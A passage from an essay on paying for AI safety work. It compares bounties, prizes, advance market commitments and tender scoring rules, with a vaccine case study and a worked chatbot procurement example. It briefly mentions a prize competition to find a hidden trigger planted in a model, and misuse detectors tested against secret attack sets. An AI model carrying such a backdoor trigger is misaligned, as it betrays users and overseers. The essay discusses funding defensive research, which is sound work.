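| Subscription | Keeping the customer | Misuse detection and threat intelligence | The seller can coast if leaving is hard |
| Per fault found | Finding many faults quickly | Systems that many outsiders can attack | Nobody looks for the difficult faults |
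| By outcome | Better measured results | Detectors that face staged attacks | Real incidents are too rare to judge by |
| Prize | Reaching the goal first | Clear goals that anyone might reach | Losers bear their own costs |
| Advance market commitment | Selling a product that meets the specification | New products that many buyers need | A bad specification buys a bad product |

Payment per fault appeals to buyers because they pay nothing if the team finds nothing, but it discourages teams from looking for subtle faults. If a team costs $1,500 a day to run and earns $5,000 per fault, it can spend just over three days on each fault before it loses money. A weakness that takes 20 days to find costs the team $30,000, so it has little reason to look for it. The team would also rather work on a badly built system with 20 easy faults than a well-built one with two. A fixed fee with a bonus for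 serious faults reduces both problems. The low hourly return on existing bounties suggests that pure bounties work best as an addition to a paid test.

Prizes work when nobody knows who will succeed and the judges can easily check the answer. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, therefore thinks they suit hardware that verifies how people use computing power, but are a poor fit for policy research. One small competition offered $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger that the organisers had planted in a model. Anyone who finds such a trigger can prove it in seconds. The drawbacks are that competitors hide useful results from each other, repeat each other's work and may not have the money to take part. Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for teams that share their findings.

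The value of some safety work only becomes clear years later. A reader commenting on Delaney's essay proposes that juries review each year's work once a year for a decade and award $10 million each time. Covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. The prizes would reward people whose contributions looked minor at first, but a small company can't pay its current salaries with a prize it may win years later.

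### Promising to buy a vaccine

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or that few can get, if it meets a published specification. Its main purpose is to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a firm has spent $2 million building a detector, it can't get that money back, so an agency can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of supplying the detector. A firm that expects this won't build it. An agency that commits to a price beforehand can't bargain it down later.

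The best-known case is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how it worked:

1. The sponsors estimated that poor countries would need 200 million doses a year.
2. A manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year for no more than $3.50 each.
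3. It received a matching share of the $1.5 billion, as an extra payment on its first doses. A promise of 30 million doses a year earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

Linking the money to the number of doses was important because, with a simple bonus per dose, a single manufacturer could have built a small factory and eventually collected the whole fund.

By 2016 manufacturers were supplying enough pneumococcal vaccine for more than 50 million children a year. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives, but they admit that nobody knows how many of those children would have got it anyway. They compare it with a rotavirus vaccine that had similar support but no advance commitment. The pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two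 vaccines, and the three economists had helped to design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, calls for more checks on the estimates.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) calculated that 82% of the fund had gone to Pfizer and GSK, which both already had vaccines close to market when the programme started (MSF, 2020). It criticised this allocation and complained that the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs to negotiate a good price.

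Kremer and colleagues respond that paying slightly too much costs far less than having a manufacturer refuse. On their assumptions, a price of $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. But they concede that both companies later accepted $2.90, so at least one would probably have joined for less. The criticism about timing seems fair as an argument that the programme did little for research, but it is a weaker argument against the programme itself, because when a vaccine is nearly ready, the main problem is getting companies to build enough factories.

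### Advance commitments for AI

Governments have begun to use this method for AI, though not yet for safety. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, published in June 2026, promised £150 million for new chips that run AI models. The chips must outperform the best existing ones, which is relatively easy to measure. Safety products need an equally clear specification.

Delaney proposes a commitment to buy devices that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Engineers could probably write a precise specification for such a device, but demand is a harder problem. Parents wanted the pneumococcal vaccine for their children, but few data centre operators would want a device that restricts what they can do, even for free. The commitment could produce working devices, but getting them installed would probably take a law or an international agreement.

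An outside misuse detector would be an easier product to start with. The specification could require it to catch 95% of a secret set of attacks, flag no more than 0.1% of innocent requests, work with models from several developers and pass a new test every year. The firm in the earlier example, which needed $2 million to build a detector, was $1.25 million short with only 15 customers. A sponsor could promise an extra $100,000 for each of the first 15 customers, or $1.5 million, enough to bring the firm into the market. If no detector met the specification, the sponsor would pay nothing.

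The sponsor would have to promise more if success were uncertain. A firm that gave itself an even chance of meeting the specification would need a return of $4 million to justify spending $2 million, so the promise would have to be at least $3.25 million. Customers should also pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues recommend this for products that are far from ready, because it stops a sponsor from buying something that meets the specification but nobody finds useful.

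Firms with a product close to market have the most to gain from lobbying over the specification, and they would press for requirements that their own product meets and their rivals' products do not. For example, a large vendor might argue for a test on its own model. Kremer and colleagues suggest asking several groups to design competing commitments before deciding which to fund.

### How a scoring rule sets the price of safety

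Most governments will buy AI through ordinary tenders, in which the scoring rule determines how much safety is worth to a bidder. In an invented example, an agency buying a chatbot gives 80 points for price and 20 for safety. The cheapest bid gets all 80 price points, and a bid that costs 20% more gets 80 ÷ 1.2, or about 67.

| | Basic | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1 million | $1.2 million |
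| Safety rating | 5 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Price points | 80 | 66.7 |
| Safety points | 10 | 18 |
| Total points | 90 | 84.7 |
| Yearly chance of a $10 million harm | 5% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Price plus expected harm | $1.5 million | $1.3 million |

For a one-year contract, Careful is the better purchase by $200,000, but Basic wins. Careful's higher rating earns it eight extra points, the same number a bidder would lose by raising its price from $1 million to about $1.11 million. Under the scoring rule, the improvement is therefore worth $111,000, although it prevents $400,000 in expected harm. Because Careful spent $200,000 on the improvement and lost, it will probably spend less next time, and the agency may never receive another bid this safe.

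Careful would have won if safety had counted for 30 points or more. But that threshold depends on these two bids, and the agency has to choose the weights before it sees any. A more reliable method is to estimate the expected harm from each bid, add it to the price and choose the lowest total. This requires a reasonable estimate of the risk, and the agency has to count harm to the public as well as to itself. If only a tenth of the harm fell on the agency and it ignored the rest, the totals would be $1.05 million for Basic and $1.21 million for Careful, and the agency would choose Basic because that would serve its own interests.

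An agency that cannot estimate the harm could set a minimum rating of 8 out of 10 and choose the cheapest bid that reaches it. Basic would have to improve or drop out. As with LEED's pass mark, bidders would have little reason to exceed the minimum, so the agency would need to raise the minimum as safeguards improve.
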